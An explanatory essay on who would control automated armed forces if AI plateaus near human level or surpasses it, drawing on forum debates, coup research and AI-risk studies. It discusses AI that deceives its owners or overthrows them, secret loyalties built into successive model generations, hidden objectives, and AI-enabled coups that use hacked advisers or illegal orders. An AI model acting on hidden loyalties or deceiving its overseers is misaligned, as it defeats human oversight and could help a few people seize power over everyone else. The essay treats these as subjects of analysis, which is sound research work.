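# Whether AI stops near human level or explodes past it, and who would then control automated forces

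## The two premises and why they matter for control of armed force

An automated force is an army, a police force or a guard in which machines do most of the work. The answer to the political question of who would command one depends heavily on what one expects of artificial intelligence. Writers who worry about robot armies usually have in mind an AI that follows its orders and is about as able as a person, or slightly less. Those who worry about an intelligence explosion expect AI to improve itself far beyond any person within a short time, after which it is no longer obvious that a person gives the orders. These expectations lead to different conclusions about who would be in command, and people can argue for some time before they notice that they expect different kinds of AI.

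That happened in the spring of 2023 on LessWrong, an internet forum where people have long debated AI risk, in the comments on a post called *The benevolence of the butcher*. The forum's *Voting results for the 2023 review* credits the post to a pseudonymous writer, dr_s. Its title comes from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest and not to his kindness, and it discusses what happens to everybody else once the owners of AI no longer need them. One commenter wrote that a person "personally keyed in" to such an AI, for example by a password that made it refuse all other orders, could wield the strength and intelligence of millions. Another replied that this would last only until the AI overthrew its nominal owner, probably a short while. dr_s answered that the whole premise was a world in which AI, "for whatever reason", stops near human level or even slightly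 below it, and that "anything goes" given a superintelligence and an intelligence explosion.

"For whatever reason" can be taken literally, because the author gave no cause for the limit and did not predict one. The limit is an assumption made to see what follows. The argument built on it can be sound even if AI never stops anywhere near human level and the world it describes never comes about.

*The benevolence of the butcher* describes a "slower take off" in which AGI remains a regular part of the economy "for a bit longer". Take-off is the passage from roughly human ability to something far greater, and AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. The post by dr_s allows that AGI might do the work better than 90 per cent of human workers, which is hardly subhuman. It describes a temporary stage, whereas the comment describes a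 ceiling. This difference matters for control of armed force. A commander who has obedient machines permanently can use them to hold power for life and pass it to an heir. One who has them for three years before much more capable AI arrives has less time, though three years may be ample for seizing a government.

A few days before making this stipulation, dr_s published *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, which considers the opposite case, a winner-takes-all explosion in which one party's obedient AI in effect conquers the world. Rival states would then have reason to strike first, since they probably could not tell a safe foreign system from an unsafe one and would not want to live under either. A commenter objected that the disagreement probably came down to how an intelligence explosion would likely unfold, and that anyone making the general case for alarm should concentrate on a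 fast take-off. dr_s granted that a slower one might be less dramatic. The second post, which grew out of an answer to a comment by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, takes up that slower case. In it, power is held not by a conquering state or developer but by a closed circle of owners, perhaps 10,000 people, who trade among themselves and leave everyone else to fend for themselves.

### Ability and obedience

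Near-human AI is AI that does most intellectual work about as well as a competent person, or somewhat worse, but not far better. A limit near human level is a level close to human ability that AI does not pass, either because it cannot or because people prevent it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, driven by AI doing the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. An explosion is one way to reach superintelligence, and decades of ordinary research might be another.

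Controllable AI is AI that reliably carries out the orders of the person or body that commands it. This is narrower than "aligned", the word most people on the forum use, which may mean that an AI follows its master's wishes or that it shares the values of humanity at large. A controllable AI will carry out a massacre if its commander orders one. The definition also leaves open who the commander is, and an AI that answers to a million people could be just as obedient as an AI that answers to one. *The benevolence of the butcher* suggests, as one remedy, giving every citizen a piece of the cryptographic key that each order to the AI requires, so that the public controls it jointly. The author could not say how to make this work, because no single person should be able to freeze the country, while thousands or millions acting together should have real power.

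The premise of the 2023 post contains two assumptions, that AI capability stops growing and that the AI obeys. The comment treated the second as following from the first when it described AI as "good enough to be a controllable worker" but not to outwit the whole human species. Limited capability does make control easier, because an AI that cannot outwit its overseers is less likely to get away with disobedience, and people can switch it off or repair it. But limited capability does not guarantee obedience. Soldiers have human-level ability, and some have deserted, leaked plans, shot their officers and overthrown governments. An AI that could not defeat humanity might likewise ignore an order, misread it, or carry out someone else's.

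In the thread under *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, dr_s was more open about what the argument assumes, describing an army of aligned AGIs as one that "can't mutiny" and is almost an extension of the body and mind of its master, "to whom we assume it ...". A commenter objected that assuming alignment in such a scenario means assuming that the solution is easy enough, or coordination good enough, to make every later AGI aligned as well. The commenter added that somebody will eventually build one that is not aligned. This objection matters more for an army than for a thought experiment, because a defence ministry buys from several suppliers and periodically replaces its software, and the good behaviour of this year's model is weak evidence about next year's.

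If developers learn to control AI far more capable than themselves, a superintelligence might carry out a government's orders as faithfully as a near-human system would. Whether they can learn this is a separate dispute, which the definition of superintelligence does not settle. AI could therefore stop near human level or far surpass it, and in either case it could be obedient or not. Each of these four combinations has a different likely holder of force.

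| | The AI is controllable | The AI is not controllable |
|---|---|---|
| **AI stops near human level** | The commander | Nobody reliably |
| **AI goes far past human level** | The leading developer or state | The AI |

The two people who disagreed in the comments differed on both premises. The one who pictured a person with a password assumed that the machines would be near human level and obedient. The one who expected the owner to be overthrown assumed that the AI would be stronger and disloyal. Neither considered AI that is near human level but disloyal, or stronger but obedient.

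A force of near-human machines that are not controllable may work on most days, then refuse an order, fire on the wrong people or take instructions from an intruder. Its commander cannot count on it, and neither can anyone who hopes to take it over, while ordinary human forces may still be able to beat it. *The benevolence of the butcher* lists, among other remedies, an AI made autonomous and distributed on purpose, so that nobody has sole control of it. The paper says this might be the surest protection against a small group of owners, provided that someone could build it safely, but also that it "creates about a thousand others", meaning other risks.

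The remaining case, a superintelligence that obeys, is the winner-takes-all world of dr_s's earlier post. It allows fewer commanders than obedient near-human AI does. Near human level, many states and companies can have machines of similar quality, and control in any one country depends on who gives orders to the force on the spot. After an explosion, a party that was a few months ahead may have an AI that no rival force can resist. The commenter under *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* who expected somebody to build an unaligned AGI sooner or later also argued that a balance of power among AGIs requires them to stay at about the same level of capability, and fails if one pulls rapidly ahead.

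The table simplifies the possibilities, since machines can be mostly obedient, or superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. A force can also move between cells during its service life. For example, a government might buy near-human, obedient robots and discover after a few years of upgrades that they no longer fit that description.

Neither assumption by itself gives an AI control of weapons. *The benevolence of the butcher* also assumes human-equivalent robotics, and one of its remedies is to forgo the robots, so that people would still be needed to produce food, minerals and steel. It expresses doubt that a society unable to stop itself from building AGI would refrain from building the robots. A commenter under the earlier post stressed that inventing an AGI is very different from "deploying an army of robots", which requires someone to weaponise the AI and give it a physical presence.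 Those steps take factories, money and time, and they are fairly hard to hide, which gives other people a chance to react.

### What commanders have needed until now

Control of armed force has so far depended on persuading many people to serve. A ruler who wants to hold a province or disperse a crowd needs thousands of others to do it, through pay, law, belief, habit or fear, and each of them can to some degree refuse, run away or warn the other side. In the thread under *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, dr_s traced this to the limited strength of any single human. People must form groups to act on a large scale, but the members want different things, and a leader who goes to extremes risks losing the moderates. An army, whatever its weapons, depends on morale and trust in its leaders. A participant in the later thread observed that people who want to overthrow a government face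 the same constraint, because they must organise many others in secret and any of them may talk, whereas an AI army "doesn't snitch". Soldiers have still fired on unarmed crowds many times, but commanders have had to get enough people to go along. Obedient machines would weaken that requirement in proportion to the people they replace, which is why some writers expect rulers to stop needing soldiers.

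### Three views and where they part

People who accept this much still divide into three camps. One holds that obedient near-human AI gives armed force to whoever commands it, whether a general, a president or a company owner. This camp, which includes dr_s, does not need superintelligence for its argument, and superintelligence would only complicate it. Another camp holds that an intelligence explosion favours the leading developer or the AI itself. Its members see near-human AI as a brief stage, and they care about who is ahead when the explosion begins and whether anyone can control the AI it produces.

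A third camp holds that law and institutions can still decide who commands automated forces. One participant in the 2023 thread argued that aligned AI makes it much easier to build an army that reports to a single person, but also much easier to ensure the AI follows the law. On this view, governments have both the right and the motive to stop rich individuals from assembling automated armies, and would notice someone building thousands of robot tanks. A critic in the thread replied that private armies were not the main danger, and worried more about a head of state or a clique of officers turning a force the government has already automated against the constitution.

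The camps disagree mostly about facts rather than values, and nobody in the exchange wanted one person to rule through control of automated forces. They disagree first about whether AI that does AI research would set off an explosion, or whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last. Even without an explosion, AI might not stop near human level, and a slow climb past that level would undo the stipulation as surely as a fast one. A limit on each machine is not a limit on a million copies working together, so the camps also dispute what large numbers of near-human systems could do, and whether a commander who had them would in practice hold something close to a superintelligence. The first camp tends to assume obedience, while the second tends to doubt it. They also disagree about how many people an automated force would still need to supply it, repair it and plan its operations,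 which matters because each of those people could refuse.

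## The view that obedient near-human AI gives force to whoever commands it

A ruler depends on willing civilians as well as willing soldiers. Officials collect taxes and sign warrants, and other workers grow food, run power stations and make ammunition. They too can refuse or deliberately work badly, and rulers have won their cooperation with wages, schools, privileges and sometimes votes.

The first camp argues that if obedient machines could do all these jobs about as well as people, the ruler would have much less reason to keep paying people. Those the ruler no longer needed could still make demands, but they would have nothing to withhold if the ruler refused. A power engineer's threat to strike, for example, would have little effect if a machine could take over immediately.

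This argument only requires machines that follow orders and can replace people at a price the ruler can afford. They don't have to be smarter than people at any step. A dictator may be better off with a slightly less intelligent sentry that never deserts than with a smarter one who thinks about politics.

### From killer robots to Robot Lords

*Near-Term Risk*, a 2013 LessWrong post, discussed a TED talk by Daniel Suarez, author of the novel *Daemon*, on lethal autonomy, a machine's ability to choose and attack a target without a human decision. By the post's account, Suarez feared that it would let a small number of people concentrate power at the expense of citizens and the other branches of government, and he wanted laws against building such machines. The post added a point Suarez had left out, that soldiers can mutiny, unlike drones. Later versions of the argument rely heavily on this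 point. The post granted that Hitler got people to follow him, but noted that he had to convince them first. It also suggested that a robot army might be quicker to raise, since a human recruit takes 18 years to grow up.

One commenter sketched a swarm of armed drone helicopters that would follow a patrol, locate rifle fire from its flash and sound, and shoot back. The drones would kill when four conditions in one line of code were met: the system is on, someone has fired, no friendly soldier's beacon is too close, and the likely error is small enough. Such a swarm needs no general intelligence, but it is far from able to police a city. A force that has to tell a riot from a market day, or find the organiser of a strike, needs something closer to human judgement, which near-human AI would supply.

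Another commenter pointed out that human soldiers commit atrocities nobody ordered. They have tortured out of boredom and cut off ears for trophies, which a drone will not do. A drone's orders can also go into a permanent log. This is a serious argument for using machines in a foreign war. It is weaker when a ruler turns the machines on their own country, because a log restrains a commander only if somebody outside the commander's control can read and act on it.

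A year later Noah Smith (2014), in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (also published in Quartz as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*), put the argument in terms of cost. Smith argued that the gun ended the rule of the mounted nobleman because a farmer could learn to use one in about two weeks. Military success then depended on motivating large numbers of ordinary people, and guerrillas with cheap rifles could still wear down rich countries with tanks and bombers. If autonomous drones become cheaper than infantry at any scale, that dependence ends. Smith connected this to a worry about jobs. People who lose their work to robots may hope to live on redistributed income, but that requires taxing the rich, who could refuse to pay if they had private drone armies. Smith compared such a country to an oil state, where the government gets its money from oil and mainly needs to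 keep the population quiet. He worried less about AIs, "if they ever exist", than about the people who would own them.

In 2023, *The benevolence of the butcher* applied this argument to a world of human-level AI. In the comments, dr_s explained why its closed circle of owners would trade only with one another. If a manufacturer pays taxes that the state gives to citizens, and the citizens spend the money on its goods, the manufacturer has given up goods just to get its own money back. By trading those goods directly with other robot owners, it can get things worth having in return.

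The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho makes the fullest economic case for this view in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He holds that owners, skilled staff and labourers have depended on one another throughout history. Even a feudal lord relied on a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries conceded wealth and power to democratic states partly because riots and strikes endangered them and stopped their factories. With human-level AI and humanoid robots, a country's output and military strength would no longer depend on the number, health or skill of its people. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to making household robots, which then grow the family's food and cotton. Because the family buys and sells almost nothing, the state has almost nothing to tax.

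Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and says he is describing a worst case. He defines the AI as performing as well as any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks, which puts it at the top of the near-human range. Most of his argument is conjecture about technology that did not exist when he wrote. The exception is a finding he cites from Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases quell it. Those systems are far below human level in general ability.

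*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 forum post, points to drones in Ukraine and predicts that military strength will come to depend on information and mass-produced smart weapons, so that a state's capacity to arm itself may have little to do with its popularity. The post also notes that rulers have long recruited police from a different ethnic group than the people they police, so that sympathy would not get in the way, and argues that autonomous weapons would have the same effect at scale.

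These writers disagree about who the commander would be. Smith feared the rich, Carvalho expects AI companies to merge with the security services, and the 2026 post is mostly about states. The mechanism they describe would work equally well for any of these commanders. Whom the machines obey depends on who pays for them, who holds the access codes and what the law is. For that reason, Paul Christiano, replying to dr_s, thought governments could extend their checks and balances to an automated army.

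### The trouble with guards

Rulers have long wanted more obedient guards, because a force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Coups caused more than two-thirds of the extraconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to earlier figures cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015).

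The dilemma is sharpest when a ruler uses the army against the public. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, observes that police and security agencies handle everyday repression but lack the numbers to stop tens of thousands of protesters. Only soldiers can do that, and the equipment and privileges that let them do it also let them turn on the ruler. Tunisia's presidents kept their army small and out of politics. When protests overwhelmed President Ben Ali's police, the army's chief of staff defied an order to help them, and Ben Ali fled in January 2011. Cuba's governments in the 1930s relied on the army instead and came under its control. In 1936 President Gómez vetoed a bill that would have expanded the army's role in rural schools, and the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, had Congress impeach him. The problem also occurs on a smaller scale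 inside secret police forces. *Preventive Repression* (2018) formally models how their agents can use their position against the ruler's interests, for political influence or corruption.

Svolik quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1741 that a sultan or emperor might drive his subjects "like brute beasts" but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". A ruler would not need to persuade reliably obedient machines, or give them estates, army-run companies or a say in the schools budget in exchange for their support.

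McMahon and Slantchev think the usual statement of the dilemma is wrong, and their correction affects what machines would change. In their model a ruler gives a general resources *m*. A force led by a general of competence *θ* beats an opponent with resources *x* with probability *θm*/(*θm* + *x*). The ruler's own defences have size 1. The general must also beat an outside threat of size *T*, which may be a foreign army or a rebellion, whether or not he has staged a coup. A loyal general who survives gets a benefit *b*, which is less than 1, and a successful usurper gets 1. Attempting a coup reduces his payoff by *c*. If *P* is the general's chance of beating the ruler and *Q* is his chance of beating the outside threat, loyalty is worth *bQ* and a coup is worth *PQ* − *c*, so he rebels when *Q*(*P* − *b*) is greater than *c*.

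As an invented example, let *θ* be 1, *m* be 4, *b* be 0.5 and *c* be 0.1, which makes *P* 0.8. Against a weak threat, with *T* at 1, *Q* is also 0.8 and the left-hand side is 0.24, so the general rebels. Against a strong threat, with *T* at 16, *Q* falls to 0.2 and the left-hand side to 0.06. The general stays loyal because the enemy would probably soon take any power he seized. A serious threat can therefore make a large army safe for the ruler to have. The danger to her arises when the general knows more about the threat than she does. If she equips him for a threat of 16 and he knows that it is really 1, she gives him both the means and the incentive to overthrow her. McMahon and Slantchev find that rulers who are unsure of the threat weaken their armies, and may end up with a force that is both too weak for a serious threat and dangerous to them if the threat is small.

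Obedient machines would free the ruler from this calculation. She could buy as much force as she could afford without having to keep it content. But this holds only while she gives the orders herself. If she hands the codes to a general so that he can run the war, he has the same temptations as before, and he no longer has to persuade any troops to join him.

### Ten commanders and one key

Suppose that a president orders ten unit commanders to close the legislature by force, that the plan needs all ten, and that each independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is only about 11 per cent (0.8^10). If machines that always obey the president replace seven of the units, the chance rises to 51 per cent (0.8^3). If they replace all ten, no officer is left who could refuse. Even machines no more obedient than the officers would make the plan more likely to succeed,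 because copies of one program tend to respond alike. If that program has an 80 per cent chance of carrying out the order, the chance that all ten units do so is also close to 80 per cent.

The 11 per cent figure applies only if the plan needs all ten units. If eight are enough, the chance that enough human commanders obey is 68 per cent, and if six are enough, it is 97 per cent. Rulers can also choose commanders who are more likely to obey. Saddam Hussein filled Iraq's security services with men from his home region, and Syria's rulers favoured their own Alawi minority, whose officers had reason to think they would fall with the regime. If each commander obeys with probability 0.98, all ten obey 82 per cent of the time.

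The assumption of independence is the most doubtful part. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing power* drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, and concluded that a coup is a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes Singh's definition of such a game as one in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". An officer who hears that the garrison has joined the plotters considers who is going to win, not just his own conscience. Plotters therefore try to seize the main radio station and announce that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. Public opinion matters less than one might hope. Good Authority's reviewer had once judged a coup in Lesotho unlikely because most citizens there rejected military rule,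 but conceded after an exchange with Singh that this was a mistake.

If officers follow one another completely, the same figure of 0.8 means that all ten obey 80 per cent of the time and none obey the rest of the time. Since nobody wants to be the only one who refused, human commanders may usually offer much less protection than the multiplication suggests, though the whole army can also refuse at once. The real figure probably lies somewhere in between, because officers' convictions matter too. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites an attempted coup in Ghana in 1967, which Singh counts in favour of his theory because the plotters controlled the messages going out. The coup failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters.

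Officers who refuse an order may not have clear legal support. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) describes the legal confusion that arises in the United States when a senior commander defies an apparently lawful presidential order to use force at home. Replacing officers with machines would therefore remove a check that was already partly informal and that worked because some officers were willing to take the risk of refusing.

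### Did mass infantry produce democracy?

Smith and the 2026 post both use history to support their forecasts. If ordinary people won political rights because armies needed them, those rights are in danger once armies no longer do. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* covers this history at length. Heavily armoured horsemen favoured autocracies, which could supply them more easily. Gunpowder then returned the advantage to larger armies, until a knight in his castle could no longer count on putting down a peasant revolt.

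The dates are hard to reconcile with the idea that the musket itself brought the vote. One commenter observed that longbows, pikes and guns were challenging cavalry by about 1200 and had convincingly beaten it by about 1500, and asked why democracy had not followed. Musketeers instead served kings for three centuries. The musket may have been necessary for democracy without being sufficient, but that is a much weaker claim. Smith himself acknowledged the difficulty that Stalin and Mao also came to power on mass armies. He answered that such rulers still had to win popular support, and that their regimes eventually softened. That is true, but the softening took decades and came after many millions of deaths.

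Another commenter argued the reverse, that easily replaced peasants with little training win nothing, and that liberty comes when the best soldiers form a class large, skilled and prosperous enough to organise, as the heavy infantry of Athens was. Somebody else credited the Athenian navy, whose warships needed skilled rowers from the middle and lower classes. In both accounts, political rights went to the group that the main weapon required, though this group was small, since citizens made up only 10 to 20 per cent of Athens's residents. If the decisive weapon today is a cheap drone with a skilled pilot, a state has to keep a large class of young engineers on its side, so this argument doesn't imply that all machines are bad for democracy. If the decisive weapon is a frontier AI model, the commenter expected power to go to between ten and a thousand technology magnates, with a few thousand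 or tens of thousands of engineers under them.

The 2026 post mentions two explanations of democracy's success that have little to do with infantry. One is that people put up with higher taxes for a state they regard as their own. The other is that elections spare a country civil wars, because a faction strong enough to win a war can usually win a vote. To the extent that these are right, democracy could survive even if armies no longer needed infantry. Commenters on the post argued at length over whether robots could hold a hostile country without mass killing. The answer depends on how many people an automated force would still need.

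None of this is a scholarly test, and the forum comments show only that the simple version fails. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader academic version. It cites the sociologist Charles Tilly for the idea that states became more responsive because they relied on citizens for taxes and labour as well as military service. The need for a motivated army and an educated workforce gave governments a reason to extend schooling and political rights. The paper also cites states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on taxpayers. Norway, which was a settled democracy before it found oil, is an exception. Existing institutions may therefore survive the loss of the dependence that helped create them, though nobody knows for how long.

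The first camp needs only the modest claim that rulers have to bargain with people whose help they require, not the stronger claim about muskets. The histories of Tunisia, Egypt and Cuba support the modest claim well, but they also show that rulers often bargain only with the soldiers. In Egypt the army got business enterprises while the public lived under an emergency law. If machines replaced such an army, the generals would lose a great deal, but life might change less for everyone else than the first camp's argument implies.

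### Seizure, dictatorship and slow loss of influence

Writers in this camp often run together three different outcomes, which need different things from the machines and different lengths of time.

A sudden seizure of power takes days, so it does not require the near-human stage to last. It does require that much of the force is already automated, that a few people control it, and that it can beat the remaining human units. The commenter under *The benevolence of the butcher* who worried more about heads of state than about private armies imagined a country that automates its armed forces to keep up with rivals. A president with politically chosen security chiefs then loses an election, claims fraud, and needs only a few loyalists to hold the important places. The commenter thought this unlikely in any particular country but worried that it could happen in one or two over about 15 years.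 Later writers call such an event an AI-enabled coup, meaning a seizure of power by a few people who use AI in place of human supporters. Some expect an AI developer to be behind it.

An obedient automated force could keep a dictatorship in power for decades longer. That is easier to defend than Smith's claim that his Robot Lords would hold power "forever", which assumes that AI stays near human level and nothing stronger comes along. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and that almost half involved the military. An obedient automated force would prevent many of the changes that involve the military, and would make a popular uprising far harder to win. The dictator would still die eventually, and a commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* listed other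 old problems of centralised rule that would remain: flatterers who hide bad news, the loss of people able to innovate and maintain things, subordinates who grow too powerful because the ruler has to delegate, and disputed successions.

People could also lose influence slowly, without anyone seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, and their argument does not require AI systems to disobey. States automate because rivals do, because it saves money, and because AI systems, if people succeed in controlling them, do not build up power bases of their own. Each step looks sensible, and crime may fall and services may improve. But the state stops depending on its citizens for taxes and no longer draws its security forces from the population they police. Elections continue, but politicians come to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing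 law means. Companies that profit from replacing people use their wealth to press for policies that favour further replacement, so changes in the economy and the state reinforce each other.

This outcome fits poorly with the view that obedient AI gives force to whoever commands it. Each machine does what its operator asks, but the result may be something no operator wanted. A commander-in-chief still has the formal authority to give orders, but relies on machines to learn what is happening and what the options are. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They argue from incentives and historical analogy, and do not measure how far the process has gone.

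The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe may also depend partly on AI improving well past human level. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their scenario and one other, observes that such scenarios assume, openly or tacitly, that AI keeps improving without interruption. Much of the argument works without that assumption, since a state can stop needing its clerks and police as soon as machines match them. But Kulveit and colleagues also describe laws too complex for people to understand and a culture that changes too fast for them to follow. Machines no cleverer than a competent lawyer would produce those only if their numbers and speed made up for their limited ability.

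## The view that an intelligence explosion favours the leading developer or the AI itself

The second camp expects AI to soon surpass the level of a competent lawyer, so it gives less weight to how many robots a general already commands. Its members disagree about whether a company, a state or the AI itself would end up in control.

### Good's argument and its proviso

Good (1966) set out the argument for an intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

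Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often quote the conclusion without the proviso, as Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* points out. They also tend to leave out the opening sentence of Good's paper, where he claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

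The proviso is hard to meet because the owner doesn't know how to control the machine and hopes to learn how from the machine itself. A docile machine will answer honestly, but one that isn't docile may give a deceptive answer, and an owner far less clever than the machine has little chance of noticing. Somebody therefore has to make the machine docile before it becomes ultraintelligent, or find a way to test its advice that doesn't depend on outthinking it.

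Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that an intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

The argument does not establish how long an explosion would take. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the step from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence might take days rather than years. The duration matters because parliaments, rivals and armies would have time to respond to an explosion lasting ten years, while one lasting ten days might be over before a parliament had met.

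### What a lead is worth

A developer or state's lead is the time its nearest rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. The faster capability grows, the larger the gap in capability that a given lead produces. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the rival. A six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable if capability doubles every six months, 4 times as capable if it doubles every three months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles monthly.

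Suppose a developer's AI capability doubles every six months until its AI can do all AI research, and every month afterwards. When the leader reaches that point, its rival has half its capability. Six months later, the rival reaches the same point, but the leader has grown 64-fold. The leader's advantage has therefore grown from a factor of 2 to a factor of 64, even though the rival has made no mistake and is still six months behind. From then on, both double monthly and the leader stays 64 times ahead. But if the leader hits a limit just as the rival starts doubling monthly, the rival catches up in another six months. Such an advantage is temporary unless the leader acts on it quickly or uses it to stop the rival from following.

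*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) says a leading developer could extend its lead by buying up more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors in the name of national security, or sabotaging their training runs. It also cites a forecast by Davidson that gives a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. A four-month lead would then be as large as the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which came out about three years apart.

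Other writers assume speed-ups of similar size or larger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the fictional American company OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Two months of OpenBrain's work equal about four years at the old pace when its AI makes research 25 times faster, and about eight years when the speed-up reaches 50-fold. None of these figures is a measurement, and all depend on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

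In these forecasts, a 64-fold lead in capability mostly means that the leader can get as much useful thinking from one chip as its rival gets from 64. It doesn't give the leader 64 times as many missiles. In McMahon and Slantchev's contest formula, competence multiplies resources, so the leader's chance of winning depends heavily on how much its AI lead raises its military competence. A force with a tenth of its opponent's resources and equal competence wins with probability 1/11, or 9 per cent. If the lead multiplied its competence by 64, the chance would be 64/74, or 86 per cent. If limited supplies of shells, fuel and trained crews meant that its competence only doubled, the chance would be 2/12, or 17 per cent. The lead would probably raise competence more in hacking, which is mostly thought, than in artillery.

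### From better software to armed force

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10^23 operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI got as much out of each operation as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies. Because each copy would work round the clock, together they would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, so the company's AI labour would equal between a quarter of that workforce and 2,500 times it.

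Some of this labour could go into weapons. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that raises trillions of dollars, builds factories and general-purpose robots, and orders the robots to make swarms of tiny drones when the government tries to break it up. The drones then target military and government officials. Machines do the design and manufacturing, so there are no employees who might warn anyone.

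The factories would still take time to build. Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, as summarised in TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), bases its robot build-up on the Second World War, when the United States went from producing no bombers to producing one an hour in three years. By the time of the robot build-up, OpenBrain is worth about as much as all the other American carmakers together and could buy Ford for $40 billion. Even the fast wartime expansion took six times as long as a six-month lead. A developer that needs weapons in bulk therefore needs AI that speeds up construction, mining and testing as much as it speeds up research, or a government willing to let the work go on.

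If a state has already automated much of its force, someone with far better cyber capabilities might seize part of it and disable the rest by hacking, which requires no factories. Davidson and colleagues think this plausible because many military systems could share the same weaknesses, especially if AI from a single developer had designed most of them in a hurry. The more a rival had automated, the more of its force the leader could seize, whereas infantry with rifles would be much safer from this kind of attack.

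An army of people can still be deceived, however. In another of their scenarios, most of the officers in such an army rely on the same AI for strategic advice. A few plotters hack the AI so that it tells everybody at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters are doing what Singh calls "making a fact", but through the AI instead of a radio station.

Someone plotting a coup in their own country may not need much force. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, because the other forces did not intervene. A decisive advantage over the whole world, large enough to defeat all rivals together, is much harder to get. A state with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines can punish an attacker even in a war it can't win. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that superintelligence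 could produce new superweapons and give one state a strategic monopoly. That depends on what physics and engineering allow, and we can infer little about either from a lead in AI research.

### Loyal machines, secret loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* is the fullest account of how a human leader could use such advantages. It focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, planning and hacking. The most likely plotters are heads of AI companies, heads of state and senior military officers. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many of them would want to seize power, and think the most plausible usurper starts with more modest aims.

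One risk is that AI systems in the army or government answer to a single person. In an example from the study, a military buys robot soldiers during a tense period with a rival. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some circumstances they carry out his illegal orders.

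This risk would remain if AI stopped near human level, because the robots don't have to be smarter than soldiers to replace them. Limited ability could make the risk worse. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI systems often have less context than people and are easier to fool with false information about recent events. A robot of modest intelligence might accept a forged court ruling that an experienced sergeant would question.

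A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve someone other than its declared user. A secretly loyal system would pursue its real master's interests flexibly, as a spy does, whereas an ordinary backdoor makes a system misbehave only on a few chosen inputs. A chief executive whose AI workforce obeys only him could order it to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of systems, which would build it into the one after. Eventually an army would buy machines that had passed every test but would obey him when he gave the signal. The tampering might be years old by the time the army began its inspections.

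Researchers have trained models that hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues describe that deception as basic and easy to discover. They judged in 2025 that inserting a sophisticated loyalty into a major system would take so much technical work that other employees would notice. Near-human AI could remove that obstacle by doing the employees' work. Hiding the loyalty from outside inspectors would be harder if the inspectors had AI as good as the developer's. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. If AI stopped near human level, secret loyalties would still be possible, and detecting them would depend heavily on what auditors were allowed to see.

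The remaining risk is exclusive access, in which a few people have much stronger AI than anyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect development costs to rise until few companies can compete. An intelligence explosion or a government merger of AI projects could then leave one project far ahead. Its executives could demand versions without safety restrictions. They could also replace the researchers who now have access to the strongest models, and hide from the public what those models can do.

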